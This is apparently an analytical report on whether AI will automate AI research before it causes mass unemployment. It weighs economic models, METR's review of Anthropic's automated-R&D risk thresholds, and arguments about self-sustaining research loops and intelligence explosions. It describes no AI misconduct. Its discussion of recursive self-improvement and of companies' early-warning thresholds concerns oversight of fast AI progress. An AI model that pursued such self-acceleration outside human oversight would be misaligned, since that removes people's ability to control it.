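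Kirgis and colleagues tested something close to this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two projects are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and newer models might do better. Still, people who have written a paper on a question are unusually well placed to notice bad answers to it, which automatic scoring can miss.

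The result also fits Anthropic's April description of the acceleration in its own work as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". In the example of the badly written proofs, AI could probably have written the filter and trained the models by mid-2026. It would have been less reliable at noticing that the experiment hadn't answered the question.

Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. METR's later finding makes a self-sustaining loop look closer but does not refute their judgment, because research can double in speed and then stay at that speed. In a self-sustaining loop, each gain also has to bring the next one sooner. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this because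 it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress towards highly automated AI research or slower progress that levels off much earlier. The two groups make different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same new data may fit both views.

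### Signs that AI research has been automated

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. Several could show whether the pace of research still depends on people. Companies could record how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, how many researchers they employ, and how much of the research budget goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than salaries. Any one of these measures could mislead. For example, a company might keep hiring researchers to check the results after AI has taken over the research.

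Each step would have different signs. With an automated coder, researchers would spend almost no time writing or repairing code. If AI could do most research tasks, the participating authors in a larger version of Kirgis and colleagues' study would usually accept the agents' results. The clearest evidence that the whole process was automated would be that AI chose the experiments and allocated the computing power, and that research barely slowed when the human researchers were away for a month. A score of 5 on nearly all of Epoch's tasks would also be evidence of this, if the tasks included deciding which methods are worth scaling up.

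A self-sustaining loop should show up as progress that keeps accelerating from one model to the next. Anyone looking for a loop would have to subtract the contribution of growing computing power. Kwa says computing power is tripling every year, which under Greenblatt's rule multiplies the total input to research by about 1.6 each year even if AI doesn't help at all.

Companies may cross their own thresholds only some time after a change has begun. Anthropic watches for the point at which AI doubles the company's overall pace. If Greenblatt's rule is right, that would not happen until researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Kwa thinks this would basically require AI to do more than 90 percent of the coding.

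People can also disagree about whether a company has already crossed its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but called it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review also concluded that the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In November the company promised to publish its own analysis of where it stands.

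METR could raise these objections only because Anthropic had given METR's researchers access. Toner and colleagues point out that the first laws requiring AI companies to be more open do not focus on automated research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals, so that companies do not have to reveal their methods to competitors.

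## How capable AI must be to cause lasting unemployment

AI that took over a lot of office work could raise unemployment for a few years. It would have to be far more capable to keep people out of work for good, because displaced workers normally move into other jobs. Holden Karnofsky uses this difference to argue that AI may be able to do scientific research before it can cause lasting unemployment. His argument is fairly convincing about lasting unemployment but much weaker about a steep, temporary rise, which would be enough for mass displacement.

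### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky, in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, compares AI that could cause a drastic, sustained rise in unemployment with AI that could automate science. His reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Workers who lose their jobs to machines normally find other work.
2. AI can therefore keep them out of work only if it outperforms them at nearly every task that anyone would pay them to do.
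3. AI that versatile would be close to AI that can do everything successful scientists and engineers do.
4. Research requires less physical skill and social contact than many low-paid jobs.
5. So AI that can do research may arrive before AI that makes low-paid workers unemployable.

Karnofsky's main example is truck driving. If AI replaced drivers and more than 3 million Americans lost their jobs, he expects they would find other work, because US unemployment was about the same when he wrote as it had been 50 years earlier, despite the automation in between. Former drivers might care for people who want human company, do intricate work with their hands, interview neighbors for surveys, or produce training data for AI. Some might work on small, picturesque farms if richer customers wanted the food. These jobs could pay well, since automation elsewhere would leave people with more money to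 spend on them. The drivers would face lasting unemployment only if AI took over all this work too.

The numbers support him on truck driving. If all 3 million drivers lost their jobs on the same day, US unemployment would rise by about 1.8 percentage points. If the layoffs were spread over ten years and each driver took six months to find work, about 150,000 drivers would be unemployed at any one time, adding less than 0.1 percentage points to the rate.

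Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013) contains an earlier and bolder version of the argument. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, guessed that AI would never cause mass unemployment because an intelligence explosion would come before moderately capable AI had time to displace people from the economy. He reasoned partly that the adoption lag wouldn't slow an AI that was rewriting its own code.

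### Do displaced workers find other work?

Yudkowsky explains the standard economic view with hot dogs. If a hot dog takes two units of labor and a bun takes one, 30 units of labor make ten hot dogs in buns. If a machine halves the labor needed for a hot dog, the same 30 units make 15. Some workers move from making hot dogs to making buns, and everyone still has a job. Something like this happened in farming, which once employed 95 percent of the population in today's developed countries and now employs about 2 percent.

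Recent data show that most displaced workers find new jobs, but many take a while or give up. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) that between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million people lost jobs they had held for at least three years, for reasons ranging from plant closures to lack of work. By January 2026, 66.1 percent of them had work, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent had left the labor force. Some had lost their jobs only weeks before the survey, and others had presumably retired, so these figures understate how many of those who want work eventually find it.

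Displaced workers' chance of finding work also depends on the economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics's *Seventy percent of workers displaced from 2017 to 2019 were reemployed* (2020) describes a strong labor market just before the pandemic. In January 2014, during the recovery from the 2008–09 recession, only 64 percent of displaced men and 58 percent of displaced women had jobs, according to the bureau (2014).

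The journalist Kevin Drum doubted that history was any guide. In *The Robot Revolution Will Not Be a Rerun of the Industrial Revolution* (Mother Jones, 2013), he argued that a machine able to do anything a person can do would create work only for more robots. That is true, but such a machine would already meet Karnofsky's condition for lasting unemployment. The harder case is AI that can do most office work and little else. People who lose one office job usually look for another, and AI could be taking over those jobs at the same time. History is therefore less reassuring about office workers than about truck drivers, who could move into work that self-driving trucks don't affect.

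### Must AI be better at nearly everything?

Lasting unemployment is even harder to cause than Karnofsky suggests, because AI would have to be cheaper than people as well as able to do their work. Yudkowsky points out that cars put horses permanently out of work because the value of anything a horse could still do fell below the cost of keeping it. People would be in the same position only if AI or robots were cheaper at every task people could do. A robot that cares for old people as well as a person does but costs three times as much won't put many carers out of work.

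People can be out of work for years even when there are jobs they could learn to do. Yudkowsky noticed that many jobs lost in the 2008–09 recession had not come back by 2013, although automation had not suddenly sped up. He suspected other causes, such as central bank policy, licensing rules that keep newcomers out of occupations, and employers who no longer wanted to train beginners. If obstacles like these are serious enough, AI could cause lasting unemployment by taking over only the jobs people have a realistic chance of getting, without being better than them at everything.

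Karnofsky's second premise therefore seems too strong for the next few years. It is more plausible over decades, because workers can retrain in that time and employers and governments can remove some of the obstacles.

### Is such AI close to AI that can do research?

Karnofsky estimates that to make low-skilled workers fully unemployable, AI would have to do everything that, say, 10 percent of people can do. That might require human-level language, logic, fine motor control and social skills, so he doubts that AI would take decades longer to do scientists' work, though he calls this an intuition and accepts that it may be wrong. A robot that can cook, clean and stack shelves might still be bad at choosing which experiment to run, and AI researchers still had to supply that kind of judgment in 2026.

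The claim that research needs less physical skill has held up better. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026. Yet AI still can't bathe a patient, as Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* points out in its description of a nurse's day. The claim is stronger for AI research than for science in general, because an AI researcher can do most of the job on a computer, while a biologist needs someone to handle the samples.

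Karnofsky's conclusion about lasting unemployment looks right. AI could take over AI research without being able to do every job, but it would probably need to be able to do nearly every job to leave most displaced workers with no work they could ever move into.

### Temporary displacement

Karnofsky leaves temporary unemployment out of his argument. He says it is a potential issue but not what people usually mean by technological unemployment, and he sees no reason to think it would differ much from the job losses and job creation that go on all the time.

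This is the biggest gap in the argument for anyone asking about the order for political reasons. Voters who lose their jobs don't know whether they will be out of work for one year or for life, and politicians may respond either way. Andy Hall's threshold for a backlash was a rise in unemployment of only two percentage points. Anthropic has published policy proposals for three scenarios with different levels of unemployment, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, so planning for job losses doesn't have to wait until people are unemployable.

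Temporary displacement could also be much larger than ordinary job turnover. The number of people out of work depends on how fast they lose their jobs and how long they take to find new ones:

> extra unemployment = workers displaced per year × average years out of work

A five-point rise in the unemployment rate would mean 8.5 million more unemployed people. If displaced workers each found a new job in three months, AI would have to displace 34 million workers a year, a fifth of the labor force, to keep unemployment that high. If they took two years, a little over 4 million a year would be enough. If they never found work, 8.5 million displaced workers in total would be enough, however slowly they lost their jobs.

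Job losses can therefore outpace re-employment even if AI can't do everything, but AI would have to displace people quickly, and their skills would have to be a poor fit for the jobs that remained. Americans seem to expect this mismatch. In a survey for *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the median respondent, who had been told that finding a job normally takes about three months, thought that someone displaced by AI who had to change occupation would need about eight. If it took that long, a rise of five percentage points in the unemployment rate would require nearly 13 million displaced workers a year.

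### A model of job losses up to 2030

Korinek and colleagues, whose paper the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, built a model that shows how much AI it might take. They treat the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. AI may be able to review contracts, but people will still review many of them without it. When someone does use AI, it either helps a worker or does the review alone. New technology also creates some new tasks for people, such as checking the AI's work. The share of paid work that people lose is then:

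> share of tasks AI can do × how often AI is used for them × share of that use without a worker × (1 − new tasks per automated task)

The model divides occupations into two groups. The cognitive group consists of managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, who made up about 62 percent of US employment in 2025. AI affects only this group's tasks. The other group includes all other workers, from electricians to cleaners. Demand for these workers rises as AI makes the economy richer, because their work complements what AI produces. For example, cheaper building designs could lead to more construction.

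There are enough jobs in the long run, but displaced cognitive workers have trouble getting them. In normal times, only 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who find a job find one outside cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues assume switching is even harder in their more drastic scenarios, because a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician and many people would be trying to switch at once. Employers also need time to advertise new positions.

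Wages also adjust slowly. If pay in cognitive jobs fell immediately to the level at which employers wanted everyone looking for such work, they wouldn't need to lay anyone off. In the model, pay closes only half of the gap to that level each year, and employers lay off the people they don't want at the current wage.

Korinek and colleagues run the model with three sets of assumptions. In the modest scenario, AI can do a fifth of the economy's tasks by 2030, people use it for a fifth of those, and half of that use replaces a worker. In the extreme scenario, AI can do half of all tasks, people use it for 60 percent of those, nine-tenths of that use replaces a worker, and AI creates no new tasks for people. These are the results at the start of 2030:

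| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of tasks people lose, after new tasks | 1% | 7% | 27% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
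| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, unemployment in the model would be 3.8 percent. Only the extreme scenario's rise of 8.1 percentage points is large enough to count as mass displacement, provided unemployment stayed high for a year. In the substantial scenario, AI does about a fifth of today's cognitive work, but unemployment rises by only 0.8 points, well below even Hall's two points.

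The extreme scenario contradicts the idea that AI must be better than people at nearly everything before unemployment can rise a lot. In it, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and no physical work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. This unemployment is not lasting, because other occupations pay a third more than they would have without AI, and displaced workers could eventually move into them. Karnofsky also expected the remaining jobs to pay well, but he focused less on how long people might take to get them.

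### Lower pay instead of unemployment

Workers could also lose a lot of income without losing their jobs. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, if pay adjusts immediately, total unemployment is 3.1 percent, lower than it would be without AI, but pay in cognitive jobs is 42 percent lower than it would have been. If pay hardly adjusts, pay in cognitive jobs ends up slightly higher than without AI, but total unemployment reaches 15.2 percent.

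The same advance in AI could cause mass job losses in a country where wages are rigid and a collapse in wages in one where they are flexible. Anthropic has cited work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh that includes scenarios in which economic output doubles while wages collapse. A large pay cut might make voters as angry as layoffs would, so the unemployment rate may be a poor measure of when AI becomes a political problem.

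### How capable is the AI in the extreme scenario?

The survey asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. From easiest to hardest in the respondents' view, these were writing business emails, keeping a small firm's books, preparing a tax return, negotiating a routine contract, building and maintaining a software product, producing a publishable scientific study, running an online business without staff, and making a Nobel-level discovery. Korinek and colleagues treat the AI in the modest scenario as able to do about three of these tasks, in the substantial scenario about four, and in the extreme scenario about seven.

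Any seven of the eight tasks include at least one of the two scientific ones. On this scale, AI that raised unemployment by eight points could do a good deal of science, while AI limited to the four easiest office tasks would raise it by less than one point. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's view, even for temporary unemployment.

But unemployment in the model depends on how much AI is used as well as on what it can do. AI that can do half of all tasks, and is used for 60 percent of those, does 30 percent of the economy's tasks. AI that can do only 30 percent of tasks, as in the substantial scenario, would do the same share if people used it for every task it can do. With the extreme scenario's other assumptions, this less capable AI would displace roughly as many workers. Nobody expects such complete adoption by 2030, but the example shows that mass displacement doesn't require a fixed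 level of ability. Some people think current AI could automate many jobs, and if they are right, the obstacle is adoption.

### Why the model doesn't predict the order

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and the model includes no date when AI takes over AI research. The economists chose how much AI's abilities would improve. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that keeps improving itself. Highly automated AI research would then come before mass displacement, but this is an assumption built into the scenario rather than a result of it.

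Research has little effect in the model. Spending on research is a share of GDP, so it grows when AI makes the economy larger. Even in the extreme scenario, this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. New ideas make workers more productive but don't make AI better at automating jobs or research, so the model cannot produce an intelligence explosion. Korinek and colleagues say they probably underestimate AI's effect on innovation, and more than one economist who reviewed the work made the same criticism. Peter McCrory, a coauthor, told Fortune in July that standard economic models allow for something like a runaway acceleration if AI automates innovation, though he didn't expect it as soon as Dario Amodei does.

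The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Better robots could take over the physical jobs that displaced office workers would otherwise move into, and temporary unemployment could then become lasting. This is the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop the model at 2030.

Falling demand could also make unemployment worse, because people who lose their jobs spend less, which can lead other firms to lay off workers. The model leaves out this effect, as well as the extra demand from building data centers, which would reduce unemployment. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

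Other data could narrow the range of scenarios before unemployment figures do. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast AI's abilities, its use and the resulting productivity gains were growing (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). In the model, almost all of the difference in jobs and pay between the three scenarios comes after 2027, so low unemployment in 2027 would be compatible with any of them.

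## The argument that software and AI research are automated first

AI would need the skills of only one occupation to take over AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, relied on this point in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI companies could set off an intelligence explosion by automating only their own research, while people elsewhere might "still be getting haircuts normally".

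The broader case that AI research goes first has four premises:

1. Computers can check code and many experiments automatically, which makes it easier to train AI to do this work.
2. AI companies gain most from automating their own research, because the gains compound.
3. The people who develop the AI are also its users, so nobody has to sell it to them, license it or retrain them.
4. The work is digital and needs no robots.

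If these arguments are right, AI will be able to do AI research early and will be used for it soon after. They are fairly convincing about programming but weaker about choosing what to research.

### Work that a computer can check

AI companies teach models to program partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. This works best when scores are quick, cheap and reliable. Code can be scored by running tests, or by timing it when the goal is to speed up a calculation. Teaching is harder to score, because a teacher may wait months to find out whether a lesson worked, and even then can't be sure that the lesson made the difference.

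AI has improved quickly at research tasks that have a known answer. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes dramatic progress on tests of whether AI can reproduce published results, where the original paper shows what the result should be.

Researchers expected this pattern but mostly underestimated the speed. For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI. All eight thought that automation over the next five years would be concentrated in tasks such as coding and debugging rather than in forming hypotheses or analyzing results. Only two expected that by 2029 AI agents could write the code and run the experiments from a plain-language description. One of the more pessimistic participants called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper bound. Two years later, agents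 did all the engineering in Kirgis and colleagues' test, and Kwa estimated that AI was making Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

The interviewees' doubts about hypotheses and analysis have held up better, because research judgment is hard to score. Suppose again that a researcher wants to remove badly written proofs from a model's training data. Nobody will know whether this was a good idea until the experiment is over, and perhaps not until the company has trained a much larger model. The machine-learning researcher Daniel Paleka, in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), points out that such feedback is sparse and arrives long after the idea. By contrast, a model can practice debugging millions of times with the compute used for a few large training runs.

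There is little sign so far that skill at coding carries over to research judgment, though it might. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that what models learn through reinforcement learning still seems to transfer only to a limited extent. Coding data is abundant, but there is much less data that demonstrates good research taste. AI companies might therefore have to record their researchers' screens or build separate exercises for most parts of the job. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a critique prompted by the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, reported no sign that language models were on the path of AlphaGo, which used reinforcement learning to become far better than any person at the board game Go.

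Aschenbrenner thinks AI could learn judgment too. An intern at a leading AI company told him about proposing experiments to a senior researcher, who kept replying that he could already predict the result. AI could practice this skill by predicting the outcomes of millions of experiments, and a computer could score the predictions. This is a good answer to part of the problem, but the experiments cost money, and predicting the result of a proposed experiment is easier than thinking of a new one.

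### Gains that compound

An AI company that automates bookkeeping gets revenue from it, while one that automates its own research gets better models. Those models speed up the next round of research and may also be better at bookkeeping. The effect could be very large once AI can do all of the research work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that companies could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

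Paleka concludes that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research, and automates other jobs only to raise or earn money. He expects this to make the automation of AI research fairly gradual, because companies always look for ways to speed up their researchers. They use each improvement as soon as it becomes available and rarely miss large, easy gains.

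Other work would change more abruptly. Paleka expects a period of a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential at tasks unrelated to AI research, because the best people are working on something else. After automating research, companies could turn to those tasks and catch up quickly. Teachers and novelists would then have less warning than AI researchers, seeing little change for years and then a great deal at once.

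Paleka's reasoning depends on how models improve. Between about 2019 and 2023, companies trained them on increasing amounts of general data, and they got better at nearly everything without anyone targeting particular skills. Since then, more of the improvement has come from carefully chosen data and reinforcement learning exercises, so skills that nobody trains may fall behind. If reinforcement learning began to improve skills it had not targeted, as he thinks it eventually will to some extent, the gap between AI research and other work would be smaller.

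AI companies' need for money also narrows the gap between the automation of AI research and that of other jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending on that scale gives a company a strong reason to build products for other industries. Forethought notes that OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, and companies that supply training data increasingly hire experts with professional credentials. AI companies are deliberately trying to automate other jobs too, though Paleka is probably right that AI research gets the most attention.

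### Developers who use their own tools

OpenAI's researchers adopted AI agents within months. OpenAI (2026) reported that its median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth were using more than $7,000 worth. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

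At 250 working days a year, $600 a day comes to $150,000, about what another employee might cost. An outside firm would want a budget and a contract before spending that much per employee.

Hours of use are a poor measure of automation, because an agent can run all night and produce work that a researcher discards. Some of Owen's interviewees also thought researchers might need to know their code in detail, which would limit how much they could hand over. Other software firms can buy the same coding agents and have staff who are used to new tools, so the short adoption lag puts AI companies well ahead of hospitals but perhaps only slightly ahead of other employers of programmers.

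The LessWrong post *AI development as the first fully-automated job* also argues that people in other fields may fear for their jobs and stall when AI developers need their help, whereas AI developers accept the risk and automate whatever they can. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some AI researchers do see a narrowing window in which their expertise commands a premium, because AI may take over more of the work of improving models. They are nonetheless still building the systems that would do this work.

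### The shortage of data elsewhere

The main argument in the LessWrong post is that AI development could be automated before other jobs because current methods need so much data. Its author used to think AI development would obviously be the last job to be fully automated, because an AI that could do it could then automate all the others. But even an AI that was very good at AI development might take a long time to collect enough examples of how people do other jobs, and might need those people's cooperation. AI developers know their own work best and can collect data on it without asking another industry.

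Forethought accepts this order in its reply but expects a much shorter gap. It argues that an AI that was superhuman at AI research could invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does, and that companies could then gather the data for most jobs in a few months. In response to the worry that such a method would fail outside the data center, Forethought distinguishes trained models from the methods used to train them. A model trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero mastered both games with the same learning method.

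This is plausible, but it assumes that AI has already become superhuman at research with the data available. Forethought concedes that missing data could delay the automation of AI research itself, so the shortage of examples of good research judgment is a problem for the LessWrong argument too. AI companies have plenty of data on how their staff write code, but may have little on how their best researchers decide what to try.

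### No robots needed

AI researchers can do their job entirely at a computer, and Aschenbrenner considers the job fairly straightforward. He points out that some of the field's biggest advances were simple, such as adding a layer's input to its output or fixing a bug. In 2024 he thought existing trends could easily bring AI to the level of the best human researchers by the end of 2027.

AI research involves no physical work, which is a good reason to expect AI to take it over before nursing or plumbing. It is a much weaker reason to expect AI research to be automated before accounting, customer support or contract law, which people also do largely on computers. Job losses would probably begin in that kind of work. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI able to do a researcher's entire job could do most other jobs too.

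Owen cites a survey in which AI researchers broadly agreed that their own occupation was among the harder ones to automate fully. Their timelines are less informative, because they ranged from years to centuries and changed with the wording of the question.

Aschenbrenner accepts that the last 10 percent of the job may be especially hard, so he also gives a slower timetable. In it, AI speeds up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, automates more than 90 percent of research a year later, and makes progress at least ten times as fast by 2028 or 2029. Going by METR's assessment, the first step looks about right for Anthropic, but an automated coder could produce that speedup without the research judgment that the later steps require.

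### Computing power as a limit

Even a company with unlimited AI researchers would have to wait for its experiments to run. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current and former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, giving the company 900 times as much mental labor. The interviewees guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed that they were very unsure.

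Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take. One said that experiments were already waiting for computing power. Companies can run more small experiments instead, but the results don't always carry over to large models. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. Someone who tried it only on a small model might therefore abandon a method that works on larger ones.

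Greenblatt's rule, which Kwa used for Anthropic, is more optimistic than these researchers. With 900 times the labor and no additional computing power, it gives:

> 900^0.55 ≈ 42 times as fast

A researcher on Google's Gemini models, quoted in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, guessed that the program would move perhaps five times as fast with ten times the computing power. That implies an exponent of about 0.7 for computing power, since 10^0.7 is about 5. If the two exponents must add up to 1, as they do in Greenblatt's rule, labor has an exponent of only 0.3:

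> 900^0.3 ≈ 8 times as fast

This falls within the interviewees' range, but it rests on one offhand guess, and there is little evidence that any of these rules holds for such a large increase in labor. Still, the uncertainty about computing power is clearly large enough to change the outcome.

Aschenbrenner considers limited computing power the most important bottleneck, but he expects automated AI researchers to use it at least ten times as effectively as human researchers do. Colleagues at AI companies agreed with him that most projects would need only a third to a tenth of the computing power if researchers avoided bugs and ran only the most informative experiments. He also reports his friend James Bradbury's counterargument that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning yet contribute little to progress at the leading companies, presumably because they lack computing power.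 Aschenbrenner replies that many of them were working on other problems and that none had access to what the companies know, which could also explain why they contribute little.

AI systems doing research would also use some of the computing power that experiments need. Inference Magazine argues that if AI's ideas are no better than those of the best people, a company short of computing power shouldn't run any AI researchers. That seems too strong for 2026, since OpenAI's heavy use of agents suggests that it finds their engineering worth the computing power they use.

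Limited computing power is a better objection to an intelligence explosion than to the claim that AI research will be automated first. Even if it kept a company's progress to only a few times its earlier pace, AI could still do nearly all of the company's research. Forethought considers a case in which software would improve only half as fast if companies stopped increasing the computing power they use for training, which would halve r, the returns to research effort. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r would fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.6–0.95, below the level needed for progress to accelerate. AI research could then be automated first without mass job losses following soon after.

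A shortage of computing power could also delay the automation of AI research. But it would delay better models for other work too, so it doesn't clearly favor either order.

### Why unemployment figures would not show it

Very few people do this research. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that teams of perhaps a thousand people in total, across all the leading companies, did most of the work on better algorithms for the most advanced models. The US labor force was about 170.7 million in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Even if all thousand worked in the United States, their share of it would be:

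> 1,000 ÷ 170,683,000 ≈ 0.0006 percent

That is about one worker in 170,000. The companies have grown since 2024, so a much higher figure is safer. According to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, OpenAI planned to have about 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, including sales staff and others who do no research. If five companies of that size dismissed everyone, 40,000 people would lose their jobs, or about 0.02 percent of the labor force.

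The unemployment rate would probably not change, because the bureau publishes it to one decimal place and a tenth of a percentage point is about 170,000 people. The household survey behind the rate is also too small to detect such a loss, since a monthly change in employment has to reach about 650,000 people to be statistically significant. Mass displacement would require 8.5 million more unemployed people, over 200 times as many as in this deliberately exaggerated case.

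The real number of dismissals could be close to zero if companies kept their researchers on in other roles.

Job losses among programmers outside AI companies are more likely to give the public warning, because there are far more of these programmers and AI that can do all the programming in AI research could probably do much of their work. But their employers would need access to that AI first. If an AI company kept its best coding model for its own researchers, programmers elsewhere could still have their jobs when AI took over the research.

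## The argument that ordinary jobs go first or at the same time

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to disrupt ordinary work well before it takes over research. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, they predicted that waves of automation would displace workers on a large scale and change public opinion about AI before AI caused explosive economic or technological progress. Their reasons are that most of the money is in ordinary work and that AI able to do all of a researcher's job could do most other jobs too.

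### Where the economic value lies

Erdil and Barnett begin with how much research and development (R&D) of all kinds has contributed to American growth. Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year. About 0.8 points of that was growth in total factor productivity, which is the part that economists can't explain by better equipment or a more skilled workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 points to private R&D. For public R&D, Erdil and Barnett rely on the economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, who credit it with a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity, or another 0.2 points. The total is then:

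> 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 points a year, and 0.4 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 20 percent of productivity growth

About half of productivity growth came from giving workers more equipment, which contributed five times as much as private R&D. The US also spends roughly five times as much on capital as on private R&D, at $5 trillion a year compared with $1 trillion.

They then compare the effect of adding AI workers throughout the economy with that of adding them to R&D. Increasing all labor by 1 percent raises output by about 0.6 percent, which they think is around five times the effect of increasing R&D by 1 percent. Even if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, which they doubt, its effect would be about 0.3 percent, half that of labor. They accept that using AI only for research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they think using it for everything else would add more.

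These figures come from a period when people did the research. Training a scientist takes decades, and few people can do hard intellectual work for more than several hours a day. AI that replaced scientists entirely would remove those limits, so the past contribution of R&D may be a poor guide to its future contribution.

### Would companies automate the most valuable work first?

AI companies might automate their own research before ordinary jobs even if Erdil and Barnett are right that automating ordinary jobs would be worth more. Suppose automating bookkeeping would be worth $100 billion a year to the economy and automating AI research only $5 billion. A company might still start with research if that were easier, or if the resulting better models would let it automate bookkeeping two years sooner.

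Erdil and Barnett argue that much of the benefit of research goes to others, which weakens companies' incentive to automate it. But an AI company can keep a better training method secret and use it in its own models. Erdil and Barnett also expected AI companies to make more money from automating routine office tasks than from building "Nobel Laureate"-level models to help biologists. That may well be true, but both are products for customers, and whether mass job losses come before the automation of AI research depends on how AI companies use AI internally.

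OpenAI's heavy use of its own agents suggests that value to the wider economy doesn't determine which work AI automates first. If computing power is scarce, some of that use means fewer sales, so OpenAI evidently thinks its own research is worth the lost revenue.

AI research has other features that could lead to its being automated early. Capable AI may be expensive to run at first, so it would make most sense to use it in place of very highly paid workers, such as AI researchers. This may not hold for long, since running costs tend to fall quickly, and financial traders are also highly paid. No law requires a licensed person to do AI research. Researchers can also tolerate a lot of failure, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, while a surgeon has to get nearly every operation right.

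Erdil and Barnett's answer to the claim that gains in AI research compound is that research needs experiments as well as researchers. They point to an estimate by Oberfield and Raval of how easily capital and labor can replace each other in American manufacturing. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, and the estimate was 0.7. If the same number applied to computing power and labor in AI research, and both mattered equally at the start, even unlimited labor could make research only about five times as fast:

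> (1/2)^(0.7 ÷ (0.7 − 1)) ≈ 5

Greenblatt's rule has no such ceiling because it assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research. Even if the speed of research has a ceiling, AI could still take over the work.

They also cited the marginal benefits of coding tools at the time as evidence of bottlenecks. This was reasonable in early 2025, but the tools have since improved a great deal, and the acceleration METR found at Anthropic makes the argument much less persuasive.

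### Does research require nearly every other skill?

To show that research is more than reasoning, Erdil and Barnett went through 14 tasks that O\*NET lists for medical scientists. They judged that AI could do 6 of them with only language, logic and mathematics, such as writing articles and grant applications. Only one of these 6 was among the five most important tasks. Medical scientists also handle toxic materials safely, prepare tissue samples and direct studies of disease. Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they required reasoning alone, skilled use of a computer, or physical presence. They concluded that to automate research, AI would need to operate software, work with human teams, keep long projects on track and often handle physical objects, and that it would probably automate many routine jobs before it could do all this.

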